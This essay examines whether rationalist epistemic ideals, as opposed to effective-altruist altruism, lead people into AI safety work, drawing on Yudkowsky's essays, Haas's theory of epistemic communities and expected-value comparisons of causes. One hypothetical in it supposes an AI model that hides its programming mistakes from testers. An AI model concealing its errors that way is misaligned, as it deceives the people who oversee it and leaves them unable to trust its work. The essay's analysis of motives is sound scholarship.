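# Rationalist Epistemic Values as a Motive for AI Safety Work

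## Rationalists, effective altruists and the idea of an epistemic community

The rationalist community is a movement whose members try to reason more accurately and act on their conclusions. It is centred on the website LessWrong and a group of related blogs, and has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Its members prize the epistemic values (standards for forming beliefs well) of accuracy, openness to criticism, willingness to change one's mind, and calibration, which means being right about as often as one's stated confidence implies. Many people who work on AI safety came to the field through this community. Many also belong to a neighbouring movement, effective altruism (EA), whose members use evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and try to do it. Because the two movements overlap so heavily, it is hard to tell which of them motivated people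 to work on AI safety.

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Some writers mean any harm, including accidents and misuse, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that definitions of the field often limit it, explicitly or implicitly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. Rationalists mostly mean the catastrophic harms. Alignment, one part of AI safety, is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many rationalists think advanced AI poses one.

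### How the rationalist community arose

The community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. About a year later he started SL4, a mailing list for people interested in such technologies. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, the list's members exasperated him. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising one's confidence in a claim as evidence comes in. He went largely quiet to do AI safety research himself, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required. He hoped to create a culture that would keep producing researchers without him.

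The teaching took the form of blog posts. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog. *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes its general theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts, known as the Sequences, to seed a new community blog, LessWrong. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013. Many core members then drifted away, some to their own blogs and some to the growing group of rationalists living near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area. A team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017.

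Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. It runs workshops where "rationality geeks", as CFAR's *Mission* calls them, can trade notes about how their minds work.

### Effective altruism and the order of events

EA has older philosophical roots, notably Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people who can relieve extreme suffering with little sacrifice are obliged to do so. Its characteristic moral commitment is impartial altruism, an equal concern for everyone's welfare, whoever and wherever they are. Its members also aim for cause neutrality, which means not deciding in advance which problem is most important to work on. They weigh global health, farm animals and AI against one another when choosing where to put their money and time.

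The name "effective altruism" came late. In 2011 two Oxford organisations needed an umbrella charity so that they could employ staff. They were Giving What We Can, whose members give away a substantial share of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote on the charity's name to 5 December 2011, when "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. The organisers did not expect the phrase to catch on. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed eight candidates for the movement's name, among them "Smart Giving" and "Optimal Philanthropy", and leaned towards one other than "Effective Altruism". By February 2013 he had added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

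Organised concern about AI among the people who became the rationalists is roughly a decade older, though it does not go back quite as far as MIRI itself. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, describes the institute's founding mission as helping humanity prepare for machines more intelligent than people. By MIRI's own account, however, Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set it up to speed up progress towards such machines. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to believe that aligning them with human values would be a problem, and the institute then moved most of its research to that problem. The safer date for the start of this concern is therefore 2003, eight years before the Oxford vote and six before Giving What We Can began in 2009.

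This order rules out the explanation that rationalists took up AI because EA had told them it was the best way to do good, since the EA movement did not yet exist. It leaves many other questions open, however.

The people who worried about AI early on may have had altruistic motives before the effective altruism (EA) movement existed, and there is fairly direct evidence that some did. In January 2003 a contributor to the SL4 wiki wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism", which argued that some ways of spending money help humanity far more than others and offered work on the singularity (the expected arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) as the best example. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in May 2007 in *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on people's failure to care more when more lives are at stake. EA's founders may or may not have picked up the words from him, but the idea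 of doing the most good was circulating among these people while they were working out what to do about AI.

The relative age of the two movements also reveals little about anyone who arrived later. A student who took up alignment in 2018 could have read the Sequences, joined an EA group at university, or done both in the same month.

Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, was concerned about AI before the community existed, and that concern helped bring it about. MIRI describes his blog posts as part of his "field-building efforts", and LessWrong gives the same account at greater length. He wanted AI safety researchers, and he taught truth-seeking, the effort to believe what is true even when it is unwelcome, partly in order to get them. His readers' motives are still in doubt, because they could have started with an interest in clear thinking and come to worry about AI later.

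### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a theory about groups of experts who share both knowledge and values, and it gives a reason to care what moves them. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

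1. **Principled beliefs:** normative beliefs that give the members a value-based reason for acting together.
2. **Causal beliefs:** views about what produces the main problems in their domain, from which they work out how possible policies connect with the outcomes they want.
3. **Notions of validity:** standards, set by the members themselves, for weighing claims and deciding which count as knowledge.
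4. **A policy enterprise:** common practices directed at a set of problems, "presumably out of the conviction that human welfare will be enhanced".

The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer are one of the theory's standard examples. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine in the upper atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, in September 1987. Haas's case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drew on more than thirty-five interviews to trace how an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials helped bring about the protocol. Its members gathered the evidence,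 took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas judged that their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because that changed the situation facing every other government and firm. The members included academic chemists, and *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* also lists Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick, a senior official at the US State Department.

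The case has all four elements. The central causal belief was that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. Data alone were not enough to reach this belief, since James Lovelock, the independent scientist who designed the instrument that found CFCs in the stratosphere, assumed they were inert and harmless. The notions of validity covered atmospheric measurements and computer models, which projected ozone levels a hundred years ahead from as many as 150 chemical processes. The policy enterprise was the regulation of CFCs. A principled belief was implicit in the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy's statement to the US Senate in October 1987 that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible for the change over Antarctica, and that further cuts were needed immediately. Chemistry supports the first claim, but the second also requires a value judgment, roughly that the harm from losing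 ozone is bad enough to justify the cost of preventing it.

### Why motives matter to the theory

Haas used the two kinds of belief to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and their coalitions |

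On this scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but no agreed purpose for using them. Keynesian economists who work together on a set of policies that express their shared views could be an epistemic community. Interest groups share a purpose but not an understanding of causes. Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined its causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

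Experts who advise governments are under pressure to say what senior politicians want to hear, or what will help their own careers. If each responded to that pressure separately, their advice would diverge. Haas argued that an epistemic community's shared causal and principled beliefs together offset or outweigh this pressure, so its members keep pressing governments in one direction even when another answer would suit them better. The values also affect where members work, since they tend to join organisations that promote what they believe in. Knowing what a community values should therefore help to predict its advice and how firmly its members will hold to it.

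Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, reports the objection of Krebs (1999) that Haas's criteria ignore members who put personal or professional interests first. The objection has some force, because it is easier to observe that members profess a shared value than to show that this value, rather than salary or reputation, guides their conduct. The same difficulty arises for any claim about what motivates people in AI safety.

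Several writers have described AI safety as an epistemic community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who studied the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a community rooted in EA and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its networks were close-knit and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and there was a risk that everyone would come to think alike. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper, describes researchers with a shared commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic harm, shared methods and overlapping funding sources. It also discusses an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field to a bundle of seven ideologies, counting rationalism and EA separately.

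If the field of AI safety grew out of EA, its principled beliefs are presumably EA's, and impartial altruism is the obvious candidate. Rationalism complicates this if epistemic ideals such as truth-seeking also lead people into AI safety work independently of EA. It is also unclear whether such ideals count as principled beliefs in the theory of epistemic communities. They look at least as much like notions of validity, and a standard for judging claims need not give anyone a reason to act on those claims.

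A person's motive can be distinct from effective altruism without being distinct from altruism. Someone who joined Yudkowsky's institute in 2003 to save humanity could not have been motivated by effective altruism, which did not yet exist as a movement, but may have been as impartial an altruist as any who came later. A mother who works on alignment so that her children will live to grow up is also acting out of concern for others, but her concern differs from effective altruism's because it is partial to her own family. A motive distinct from any kind of altruism might be that of a researcher who took up the work because the problem was absorbing, or of one who could not refute the argument for it and thought it dishonest to go on as before. Even the second researcher might not have acted on the argument if he had cared nothing for the people it implied were in danger.

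## What rationalist writers say truth-seeking is for

The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's essays, so they are the natural source for its members' views on the purpose of truth-seeking. Several essays about motives complicate the idea that a love of truth could lead someone into AI safety, because Yudkowsky did not believe it was enough to take anyone very far.

### Three motives for seeking truth

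In *Why Truth?* (2006), Yudkowsky gives three reasons why someone might want the truth: curiosity, practical use and moral duty. He thinks a person's reason for wanting it affects which ways of thinking they should count as good and which questions they will work on first.

Curious people rank questions by how much they appeal to their taste. They may put more effort into a hard question they will probably fail to answer than into an easy one, because the hard one is more fun. Yudkowsky admires curiosity as a motive for its purity and defends it against the complaint that emotions have no place in rational thought. He calls an emotion irrational only if it rests on mistaken beliefs or bad ways of forming beliefs. It is rational to fear a hot iron near your face, and irrational to stay calm because you wrongly think the iron is cool.

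Some people want truth because they need facts to reach another goal. An aircraft designer needs to know some aerodynamics, and someone who wants chocolate milk needs to know whether the local shop has any. People with this motive rank questions by the expected value of the answers, which depends on how likely they are to find an answer that changes their choice and how much that choice matters.

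People who seek truth out of moral duty believe that truth-seeking is noble, or that society needs it and everyone is therefore obliged to do it. They rank questions by their ideals about which truths are most important or when the duty is strongest. They are also more likely than people motivated by curiosity to expect others to seek truth, and to reproach anyone who deliberately avoids it.

Suppose a researcher has a free month and two possible projects. One is an elegant mathematical puzzle about how a perfectly rational agent would reason about copies of itself. The other is a dull test that runs an AI model through thousands of routine programming tasks to see whether it hides its mistakes. If she is curious in the ordinary way, she will choose the puzzle, partly because it is difficult.

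If she wants truth for practical use, she has to compare the expected benefits of the two projects. Suppose her company will release the model unless the test finds a problem. She estimates a 10% chance that it will, and thinks that holding back a faulty model would prevent 200 units of harm, so the test is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20. She has a 2% chance of solving the puzzle, and a solution would improve later models by 500 units, so the puzzle is worth 0.02 × 500 = 10 and she should run the test. If her chance of solving the puzzle were 5%, however, it would be worth 25, and she should choose the puzzle, as a curious researcher would.

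If she acts from duty, her choice depends on what she thinks her duty is. She will run the test if she believes nobody should release a product without looking for its faults, and work on the puzzle if she believes the deepest truths are the noblest.

Yudkowsky's scheme has no separate place for altruism. It comes in under practical use, which always depends on some further goal. The 200 units of harm might fall on strangers, on the researcher's own children or on her company's share price, and the arithmetic would be the same. Moral duty, in his sense, is a duty to seek truth, which a person could feel strongly while caring little about anyone's welfare. (Whether such a duty is a principled belief in Haas's sense is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

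### Why Yudkowsky distrusts duty

Yudkowsky accepts the moral ideal but is suspicious of it as a motive, because people who see rationality as a duty can easily learn the wrong rules. His example is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who stays calm even when alarm would be appropriate. Spock also states the ship's chance of survival to four significant figures, though his estimate is usually far too low. Someone who feels a duty to reason like Spock will get wrong answers and still insist that they reasoned properly.

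A practical goal exposes mistakes in a way that duty and curiosity do not. If a plane falls out of the sky, its designer knows he made a mistake somewhere. Yudkowsky points out that stories about gods and heroes told around campfires satisfied people's curiosity, and nobody noticed anything wrong with them.

*The Meditation on Curiosity* adds a psychological objection to examining beliefs out of duty. People who do this want to have investigated their beliefs more than they want to investigate them. They think of a few objections, find a reply to each, and stop when they feel they have done their duty. By then they are confident enough to keep their original plans, but not so confident that other rationalists would find it incredible. A curious person instead looks for whatever seems most likely to change their mind, and does not care in which direction.

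Nobody can become curious by an act of will, though, so Yudkowsky looks for ways to make dutiful investigation more honest. One is to remember a result from probability theory that he calls conservation of expected evidence. Before a person sees a piece of evidence, the average of the confidence levels it might leave her with, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must equal her present confidence. For a claim H and a test result E:

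P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Suppose the researcher is 70% confident that the model does not hide its mistakes. She expects a clean result with 90% probability, and a clean result would raise her confidence to 75%. A bad result must then lower it to 25%, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. If she thinks a clean result would reassure her but a bad one would make no difference, her beliefs are inconsistent. Yudkowsky hopes that people will take a real interest in the answer once they see that each new piece of evidence could move them either way.

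### Something more important than rationality

In *Something to Protect* (January 2008), Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a rationalist must value something more than rationality. He asks how people become good at reasoning. He has readers imagine 500 people in danger and two ways of helping them. One would certainly save 400. The other has a 90% chance of saving all 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, so it saves 450 on average. Many people prefer the certain option, and some believe that rationality means preferring certainty.

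Yudkowsky then supposes that the reader's daughter is one of the 500, though the reader does not know which. Her chance of survival is 80% under the certain option and 90% under the gamble. A father who sees this has a strong reason to give up his belief that certainty is rational, but a man who cares most about being rational, and who thinks rational people choose certainty, lacks that reason. The father favors his own daughter, but Yudkowsky adds that everyone in the crowd is somebody's son or daughter, so altruists should take the gamble too.

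His evidence for the general claim is thin, consisting of a very brief history of science and his own recollections. He argues that experimental science displaced authority because it produced technology that worked, and that reasonable-sounding arguments alone would not have done it. He also says that he grew up believing strongly that he ought to be rational, but that this took him no further than what others had taught him. He says he improved only once he had "something terribly important" to do.

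In the essay, Yudkowsky still thinks nobody becomes an expert rationalist without loving truth, just as few great composers can have hated music. He also insists that a rationalist should never deliberately believe something false because it is useful. One reader objected that people who value something above rationality will abandon rationality as soon as the two conflict, as most people already do. The example of the daughter suggests a reply, since a father who wants her to live gains nothing by misjudging her chances. This reply is good where mistakes soon come to light, but weaker for AI safety, because Yudkowsky told another reader that he did not expect to learn whether he had succeeded for at least ten years. In the meantime, people strongly attached to the cause could defend bad reasoning as easily as correct it.

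Yudkowsky deliberately left his own purpose out of the essay because he thought the lesson applied to any cause. In a sequel in February 2009, he wrote that he was moved by the thought of a future much better than the past, in which people now in sorrow have been rescued and children grow up without ever knowing a world like ours. He saw no reason to leave anyone behind. He emphatically denied that his purpose was AI. He also considered the pattern of human values, which so far exists only in human brains and which he feared a powerful AI might destroy, but decided that this was "not quite it either". He worked on building an AI that shared human values because he considered it, for all its danger, the safest and shortest way to that better future.

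This purpose is very close to impartial altruism. It covers everyone alive and people not yet born, without favoring any group. Yudkowsky writes about humanity, though, and does not discuss the welfare of animals, which many effective altruists also care about.

The founder of the tradition did not offer truth-seeking as a sufficient motive. By his own account, the cause came first and made him a better rationalist, so he is a poor example of someone led to AI safety by epistemic ideals. He advises against looking for a cause to take up as a hobby, but suggests that people who learn to multiply, as in the choice between 400 lives and 500, may recognise "a drastically important cause" when they meet one. On this view, clear thinking directs a motive that comes from concern for other people.

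Yudkowsky's readers may have been different. One commented on the 2008 essay that nothing was desperately important to them except believing true things and not false ones, and asked whether they were doomed. Yudkowsky replied that he could not answer from experience, because his own purpose had come to him without his looking for it, and asked whether true beliefs were really what the reader wanted most in the world. The exchange is some evidence that a person can care about truth above everything else, or at least feel that they do, but not that such a person would go on to work on AI.

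### Truth before other causes

Robin Hanson, who started the Overcoming Bias blog with Yudkowsky, thought people needed to become more rational in order to choose a cause, whereas Yudkowsky thought they needed a cause in order to become rational. Econlib, an economics website, summarises a talk in which Hanson urged people to take up the cause of overcoming bias before any other. He argued that anyone with a cause will find that others disagree with it, if only about how important it is. Those who disagree are usually more right than one thinks, so the cause may be a mistake, and it makes sense to become less biased before committing to it.

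*Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*, a later essay addressed to effective altruists, makes the stronger claim that people who do not actively seek truth have too little contact with reality for it to make sense for them to have goals, let alone achieve them. The essay puts truth-seeking before every other principle, but still for the practical reason that people need the truth because they have goals.

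Yudkowsky also expected truth-seeking to serve many goals besides his own. In *Rationality*, an essay on the common interests of different causes, he proposes that atheists, campaigners for legal marijuana and others should all help to spread clear thinking, since each cause needs supporters who can face inconvenient facts. He accepted that some of the rationalists he trained would not be interested in his own project. At his request, LessWrong was to open with a two-month ban on discussing the kind of AI he hoped to build, partly to keep the subject from taking over the site. He guessed that if AI had not posed a problem, he would have spent more or less his whole life promoting rationality.

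If the same ideals serve atheism, drug reform and AI safety, they cannot by themselves explain why someone chose AI safety. That person must also have believed something about AI and had some reason to act on it.

### From private discipline to public argument

In 2006 Yudkowsky also published a list of twelve virtues for rationalists. Eight have familiar names: curiosity, argument, humility, simplicity, precision, scholarship, empiricism and perfectionism. The other four are less familiar. Relinquishment is the willingness to give up beliefs that prove false. Lightness means yielding to evidence at once rather than grudgingly, and evenness means holding welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard. "The void", which he says has no proper name, means aiming at the correct answer rather than at any rule for finding it.

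Most of these virtues concern how a person handles his own beliefs, and someone could practise them alone. None of them is benevolence, though argument comes closest, since it requires exact honesty "for the sake of others and also yourself". A selfish person could have nearly all of them, so as ideals they are distinct from altruism. But the list also includes a warning that the art of rationality needs a purpose outside itself, an idea Yudkowsky made the centre of an essay two years later.

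Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who has followed the community since it gathered on Hanson's blog, describes how its idea of truth-seeking later changed. The Sequences drew on psychology experiments that seemed to show that small details of people's surroundings controlled their behaviour. In one, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Rationalists hoped that anyone who knew about such effects could resist them. In the replication crisis, other researchers repeated many of these experiments and failed to get the same results. The hope of training individuals to be exceptionally rational also faded. When Brennan moved to the Bay Area in 2014, people who had attended CFAR workshops routinely said the main benefit was socialising with other alumni.

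The crisis also gave rationalists something to do, because they found that lay people with some common sense and a few rules about study design could often spot bad research that professors had missed. A person who explains publicly why a study is bad improves everyone's beliefs as well as his own, and Brennan says rationalists came to see truth-seeking as a social project. Leadership of the community passed from CFAR to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Brennan thinks friends are better placed than the person concerned to notice when he is hungry, flattering himself or being unfair to someone he dislikes. Brennan guesses that if the whole community rewrote the twelve virtues today, argument would make up at least eight of them.

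The new approach depends on the premise that people who argue openly tend to end up with true beliefs. Brennan concedes that beliefs also spread because they are simple or flattering, or because someone charismatic holds them, and claims only that argument makes people more likely to reach the truth when other things are equal. Some people reject even this. The neoreactionary blogger Mencius Moldbug holds that public debate always moves to the left, regardless of the truth, and some on the left hold that people's beliefs follow their class interests.

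Yudkowsky distrusted moral duty as a motive for truth-seeking, and he treated the belief that society needs truth-seeking, and that everyone therefore owes it, as a form of that duty. A rationalist who checks other people's claims for the benefit of the whole community is closer to this motive than to curiosity. Yudkowsky worried about people who stop investigating once they feel they have done enough. Public criticism may reduce this problem, because critics can continue after the people they criticize have stopped.

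Brennan describes effective altruists as people who apply the rationalists' collective truth-seeking to the question of how to improve the world. Someone who cites truth-seeking as a reason for their work could therefore have learned the ideal in either movement.

### Which ideals rationalists share with scientists

Many of these ideals are much older than LessWrong. *Scientific Integrity and the Ethics of 'Utter Honesty'*, by the philosopher of science Pennock, starts from a speech that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to graduating students in 1974. Feynman asked them to go beyond not lying and report everything that might make their own experiments invalid. Pennock treats honesty as a scientific virtue because scientists aim to satisfy their curiosity about the natural world and cannot do so without being honest.

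Working scientists describe similar values. American Scientist's *Scientists Reflect about Ethics and Trust* (2021) contains excerpts from a project that interviewed 1,100 scientists about their values, in which they praise curiosity, scepticism, honesty and respect for evidence. The excerpts are a selection and do not show how many scientists held each view, but these ideals are clearly not unique to rationalists. Yudkowsky does not claim that they are, and he describes his younger self as a "Traditional Rationalist" in the manner of Feynman. Most good scientists would also endorse relinquishment, evenness, empiricism, simplicity, humility, precision and scholarship, at least in their own fields.

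Rationalists are distinctive partly because they apply these standards to everything. Pennock treats honesty in research as a professional value that broader human values can sometimes override, as when physicists keep the details of nuclear weapons secret. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects people to reason about their daughters' lives, their politics and their choice of cause as carefully as they would about an experiment.

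Rationalists are also willing to draw conclusions from less evidence than the scientific method requires. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008), the scientific method can depart from the exact Bayesian answer because it requires overwhelming experimental evidence instead of relying on individuals to reason well. Yudkowsky thought that a careful individual could sometimes reach the right answer sooner. This matters for AI because no smarter-than-human system existed in 2008, so anyone who insisted on experimenting with one would have had to wait.

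The other difference is in what people do once they are convinced. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), names two rationalist virtues that are not among the original twelve. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", the readiness to pursue one's goals by unusual means, even if that involves breaking rules. Brennan notes that rationalists were among the first to warn about AI, but considers the combination of these virtues dangerous because a person who acts on a strange theory can do harm if the theory is wrong.

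Physicists and chemists also value curiosity and honesty, but most of them never took up AI safety. If epistemic ideals did draw rationalists to the field, they were probably ones that scientists do not generally share, especially the willingness to act on an argument before any experiment has settled it.

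## How to tell epistemic motives from altruistic ones

A rationalist may take a job in alignment because she enjoys the puzzle, feels bound to act on an argument she accepts, wants to save humanity, or wants to save her children. She would do much the same work in each case, so one can infer little about her motive from her work.

Asking an AI safety researcher about her motives is of limited help. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a review of psychological experiments on why people help each other, warns that people often do not know their ultimate goals or will not admit to them. Observing a behaviour that could serve either of two goals does not show which one is ultimate. One can test this by changing the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves one of the goals. If the person carries on regardless, that goal was not the ultimate one. For example, a teacher can tell whether a student cared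 about the subject or only the grade by seeing whether he stays interested after the grades are in.

Psychologists have used this method to test whether sympathy is selfish. People who feel sorry for someone in pain might help for that person's sake, or to end their own discomfort. The experimenters gave some participants an easy way to leave without helping. Those who felt little sympathy helped less often when they could leave easily, but those who felt a lot still helped at a high rate, so they were probably not trying to end their own discomfort.

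### Four motives and four tests

Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002), in *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, define a motive by its ultimate goal, which is what a person seeks for its own sake. Other goals are only means to it, and people drop them when they find an easier way to reach it. For example, a business executive who backs a plan for bicycle paths to improve his public image will lose interest if he finds an easier way to improve it. Batson and colleagues distinguish egoism, altruism towards particular individuals, "collectivism" (concern for a group) and "principlism" (the wish to uphold a moral principle).

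Their list needs some adjustment to fit AI safety. What they call altruism is mostly felt for people who are close or similar to oneself. It therefore belongs with egoism under partial concern, which is concern for oneself, one's family and friends, or another group one belongs to. Impartial altruism could be collectivism, if the group is all humanity, or principlism, if the principle is that everyone's welfare counts equally. A felt duty to act on one's beliefs is principlism with a different principle. Curiosity has no place of its own in their scheme, but it needs one here, because a researcher who wants an absorbing problem behaves differently from one who wants money. (Yudkowsky's three motives were reasons for wanting the truth, whereas these are reasons for taking the job.)

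The table gives the likely behaviour of an AI safety researcher who has only one of the four motives.

| Motive | Another cause would do more good | The problem becomes boring | Someone refutes the case for AI risk | Building more capable AI is equally interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Curiosity** | Stays | Leaves for a better puzzle | Stays if the puzzle is still a good one | Could do either; pay or colleagues may decide |
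| **Felt duty to act on one's beliefs** | Moves only if she believes she ought to do the most good | Stays | Leaves | Refuses while she believes it is dangerous |
| **Impartial altruism** | Moves | Stays, unless boredom ruins her work | Leaves for the next-best cause | Refuses, unless she thinks it would do more good |
| **Partial concern** | Stays if the other cause helps only strangers | Stays while she thinks her work protects her own people | Leaves, with no particular cause to go to | Depends on which would leave her own people better off |

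Boredom is the best test for curiosity, and the offer of a better cause is the best test for impartial altruism. Duty is the hardest motive to isolate, because a duty to act on one's beliefs demands different things depending on what those beliefs are. If the researcher believes she should help everyone equally, she will behave like an impartial altruist in all four columns. Asking how she would feel about leaving her work to an abler colleague may separate the two motives. An impartial altruist could leave untroubled, since the work would still get done, but a dutiful person might feel that she was no longer living by her beliefs.

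Luke Muehlhauser's career includes something close to the first test. He ran MIRI until June 2015, when he left to investigate nutrition science and other areas for the Open Philanthropy Project. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) presents the move as an example of useful exchange among people who are not "permanently wedded to a single cause area". An impartial altruist would make this move if he thought he could do more good elsewhere, and someone who worked on AI only to protect his family would have had little reason to. But the new job may also have appealed to him for other reasons, such as curiosity.

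### The effective altruist's route to AI safety

In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), two years before he left the institute, Muehlhauser set out the effective altruist's reasons for working on AI. MIRI used "Friendly AI" to mean smarter-than-human AI with humane and stable goals.

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how few people already work on it and how little money it receives, which matters because the first efforts usually achieve the most. Tractability is how much progress further effort would bring. Muehlhauser's argument fits these headings fairly well, though he does not use them.

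Most of it concerns scale, and he takes this part from a dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Humanity could survive for billions or trillions of years, so nearly all the good it might ever do lies in the future. Extinction this century would prevent almost all of that good, and a future full of conflict and poor decisions could prevent much of it. Actions that improve humanity's long-run course therefore matter far more than actions that only help people now. Muehlhauser adds that machine superintelligence is probably inevitable, and that the values people build into it could override every other trend. He compares the situation to sending a probe to distant solar systems that the expansion of the universe will soon put out of reach. Events on Earth can affect those systems only by affecting what is in the probe.

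Beckstead suggested a more formal version, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends on how machine intelligence develops much more than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
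5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of doing Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought the fourth step, on tractability, was the most dubious and the least explored. Better forecasting, research on strategy, or spreading rationality and effective altruism might do more. He said less about neglectedness, but he worried that the world's elites would not find the problem fashionable until AI was only a few decades away, which might leave too little time for the mathematics.

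Beckstead also described how a more ordinary cause could turn out to matter more. Solving iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of additional first-rate thinkers two generations later, and they might help humanity through a dangerous century. He did not think this likely, but anyone who works on AI for his reasons should be ready to switch to iodine deficiency if the scenario turned out to be true, whether or not they find nutrition interesting.

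### Fear for people now alive

The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander thinks most people do not need the far future as a reason to care about AI. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he points out that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If those dates are right, anyone under about fifty has a personal stake, and nobody has to persuade them first that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do.

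More recent estimates support his point. In February 2026, people attending a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. These estimates are probably higher than those of AI experts in general, because the respondents had already decided that such risks deserved their attention. Disempowerment also need not mean death, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10%, but even a 5% chance of dying with one's whole family is frightening.

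Alexander appeals to partial concern with the phrase "you and everyone you know", but his arithmetic counts everybody alive. He reckons that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones. This is impartial altruism restricted to living people. It departs from longtermism but not from effective altruism, since a donor who buys malaria nets for strangers already thinks this way.

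Eli Lifland, a forecaster, checked whether concern for living people is enough to put AI first. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, took a 10% risk from AI and assumed that $100 million a year for thirty years would reduce it by a hundredth of its size. The cost per life is then:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01) = $375

His comparable figures were $450 for animal welfare, measured in human-life equivalents, and $4,500 for GiveWell's global health charities. AI comes out ahead, but he considered the inputs too rough for even a tenfold or hundredfold difference to settle much. A commenter who had written on the question for 80,000 Hours added that further donations might achieve ten to a hundred times less than the first billion dollars, which would put AI roughly level with malaria nets or well behind them. If Lifland's 10% is replaced with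 the 25% from the 2026 survey, the cost falls to $150, assuming all of that risk is extinction and the money still reduces it by the same proportion, but this change is small compared with the other uncertainties.

A person who counts all living people equally could therefore choose AI safety without considering future generations, though modest changes to the estimates could lead them to choose a different cause.

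### What one career does for one family

Partial concern does much worse by the same arithmetic. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a researcher's whole career reduces the risk of extinction by one in ten million. The expected number of lives she saves depends on whom she counts:

- Everyone alive: 8,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 800 lives
- Herself and ten people she loves: 11 × 0.0000001 = 0.0000011 lives, or about one millionth of a life

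An impartial altruist has a very strong reason to take the job, but for someone who cares only about those eleven people, the benefit is almost nothing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries at about 0.07% a year. At that rate, decades of her work would help those eleven people as much as sparing one healthy 22-year-old about fourteen hours of the ordinary risk of death.

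Her fear may still be reasonable. If AI had a 25% chance of killing all eleven, she should expect to lose 2.75 of them, and her career would reduce that to 2.7499989. Although the size of the risk explains her fear, only the amount by which she can reduce it would justify the career.

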